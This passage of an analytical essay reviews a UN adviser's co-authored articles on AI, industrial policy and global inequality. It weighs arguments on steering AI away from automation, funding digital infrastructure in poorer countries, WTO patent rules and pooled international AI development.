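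Sirimanne and Fu call for a popular movement like those for women's suffrage and civil rights, an unusual proposal for a UN adviser. They may not want to leave the matter to governments because the CSTD can only make recommendations.

### Should governments steer AI away from automation?

Much of the article depends on the claim that public money can and should push AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Critics of industrial policy doubt that governments can do this well. The economist Veronique de Rugy (2026), in *Et Tu, World Bank?*, argues that protected industries become political actors and press for more support as they grow less competitive. She thinks poor countries can least afford the waste.

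Officials would have to tell in advance whether an AI project will replace workers or assist them, which is hard because the same model can do either. A program that drafts medical notes can give a nurse more time with patients or let a hospital employ fewer nurses, and the employer makes that choice after the government has spent the subsidy. Automation also lowers prices, so a government that discourages it may be giving up cheaper services for the people it means to protect.

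The best reply is that the market also favours some kinds of technology over others. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2020) points out that companies in rich countries develop technology for places where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. India and Brazil face relatively high capital costs and would do better with methods that use more labour, but nobody in rich countries has a reason to invent them. Farming has a similar problem, because seeds developed for temperate fields may not suit tropical ones. Without some public support, useful tools for poor countries may never exist.

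The World Bank has also become friendlier to industrial policy. It now considers such policies far easier to copy than economists once thought, because workers are better educated and governments manage their economies better than in the 1990s. But its review of 183 national growth strategies gives de Rugy some support. Every country targeted at least one industry, and developing countries chose their targets more indiscriminately than rich ones.

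This reply is a stronger argument for funding neglected work, such as crop advice in local languages, than for holding automation back. A poor country has little influence over the automation that threatens it most. United Nations University warns that AI is taking over the call-centre work, data entry and transcription that started the service export booms in India, the Philippines and Kenya. The customers are often foreign companies, so a subsidy from the Philippine government won't stop an American bank from installing a chatbot.

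International organisations still disagree about the question in Sirimanne and Fu's title. *What will AI do to global inequality?* notes that the World Bank's 2026 development report calls AI a "lifeline" for developing countries, while the UN Development Programme expects inequality between countries to rise after falling for fifty years. Sirimanne and Fu think either could happen, depending on policy.

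### The January 2026 article with Taffere Tesfachew

Her second article, written with Taffere Tesfachew of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, is about industrial policy. The Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune published it on 31 January 2026. The byline still lists her as senior adviser to the Secretary-General. An undated UNCTAD speaker page that lists her as a director is out of date.

Sirimanne and Tesfachew (2026) observe that rich countries have returned to the subsidies they used to criticise. The United States, the European Union and China accounted for almost half of the more than 2,500 industrial policy measures introduced in 2023. Poorer countries are less able to do the same. Many lack reliable power and internet connections. World Trade Organization rules restrict several tools that East Asian countries used to industrialise, including export subsidies and requirements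 to buy local parts. In many developing countries, wages and debt service take up to 80 per cent of public spending.

They advise poorer countries to leave building large models to others. Deploying a model costs a fraction of developing one, and a doctor or teacher can use ChatGPT without a data centre. They suggest using it to help overstretched clinics and schools and to advise farmers on the weather.

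This advice is more practical than the 2025 article but hard to reconcile with it. In 2025 Sirimanne said investors were wasting money on general AI and should prefer narrower models. Less than a year later she recommended "sophisticated frontier models", the most capable general systems, which exist because investors spent that money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for example, was founded to build artificial general intelligence. Her earlier demand for data sovereignty is also harder to meet if a country's clinics send patients' details to a foreign company. Running an open-weight model at home would keep the data there, but the country would have to buy the computers that her new advice was meant to make unnecessary.

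Sirimanne and Tesfachew compare AI to the mobile phone, which let many countries skip landlines. The comparison is limited because AI doesn't replace missing electricity or internet connections the way mobile masts replaced missing telephone wires. They acknowledge this, writing that hopes for AI-led growth are little more than rhetoric without these foundations.

They propose paying for the foundations with more aid, better tax collection, and guarantees and public funds that attract private investors. Digital technology receives barely 2 per cent of the aid donors give to support trade. Their example of better tax collection is ASYCUDA. They report that customs revenue in Angola rose 44 per cent in one year and 13 per cent in the next, and that revenue in Iraq rose more than 120 per cent in a year. In Bangladesh it grew by about 11 per cent a year over several years.

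These figures need the same caution as the ones she gave governments in 2024, and the byline doesn't mention that Sirimanne had overseen ASYCUDA for eight years. Still, the suggestion is sensible, because customs software, though much less glamorous than AI, can start bringing in money soon after officials begin to use it.

They also want the World Trade Organization to loosen its patent rules so that technology can spread, as medicines once did through compulsory licensing. This could help with clean energy equipment but would do less for AI, because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the trained files secret, and a patent license wouldn't provide those files.

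Finally, they propose that developing countries pool money and expertise, as European governments did at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries with similar diseases and climates could share the cost of tools that none of them would build alone. This would answer Acemoglu's complaint more directly than anything else in either article, because the countries that need the tools would decide what to build. They would also have to agree on who pays and where the computers go, and Sirimanne and Tesfachew don't explain how they would reach that agreement.
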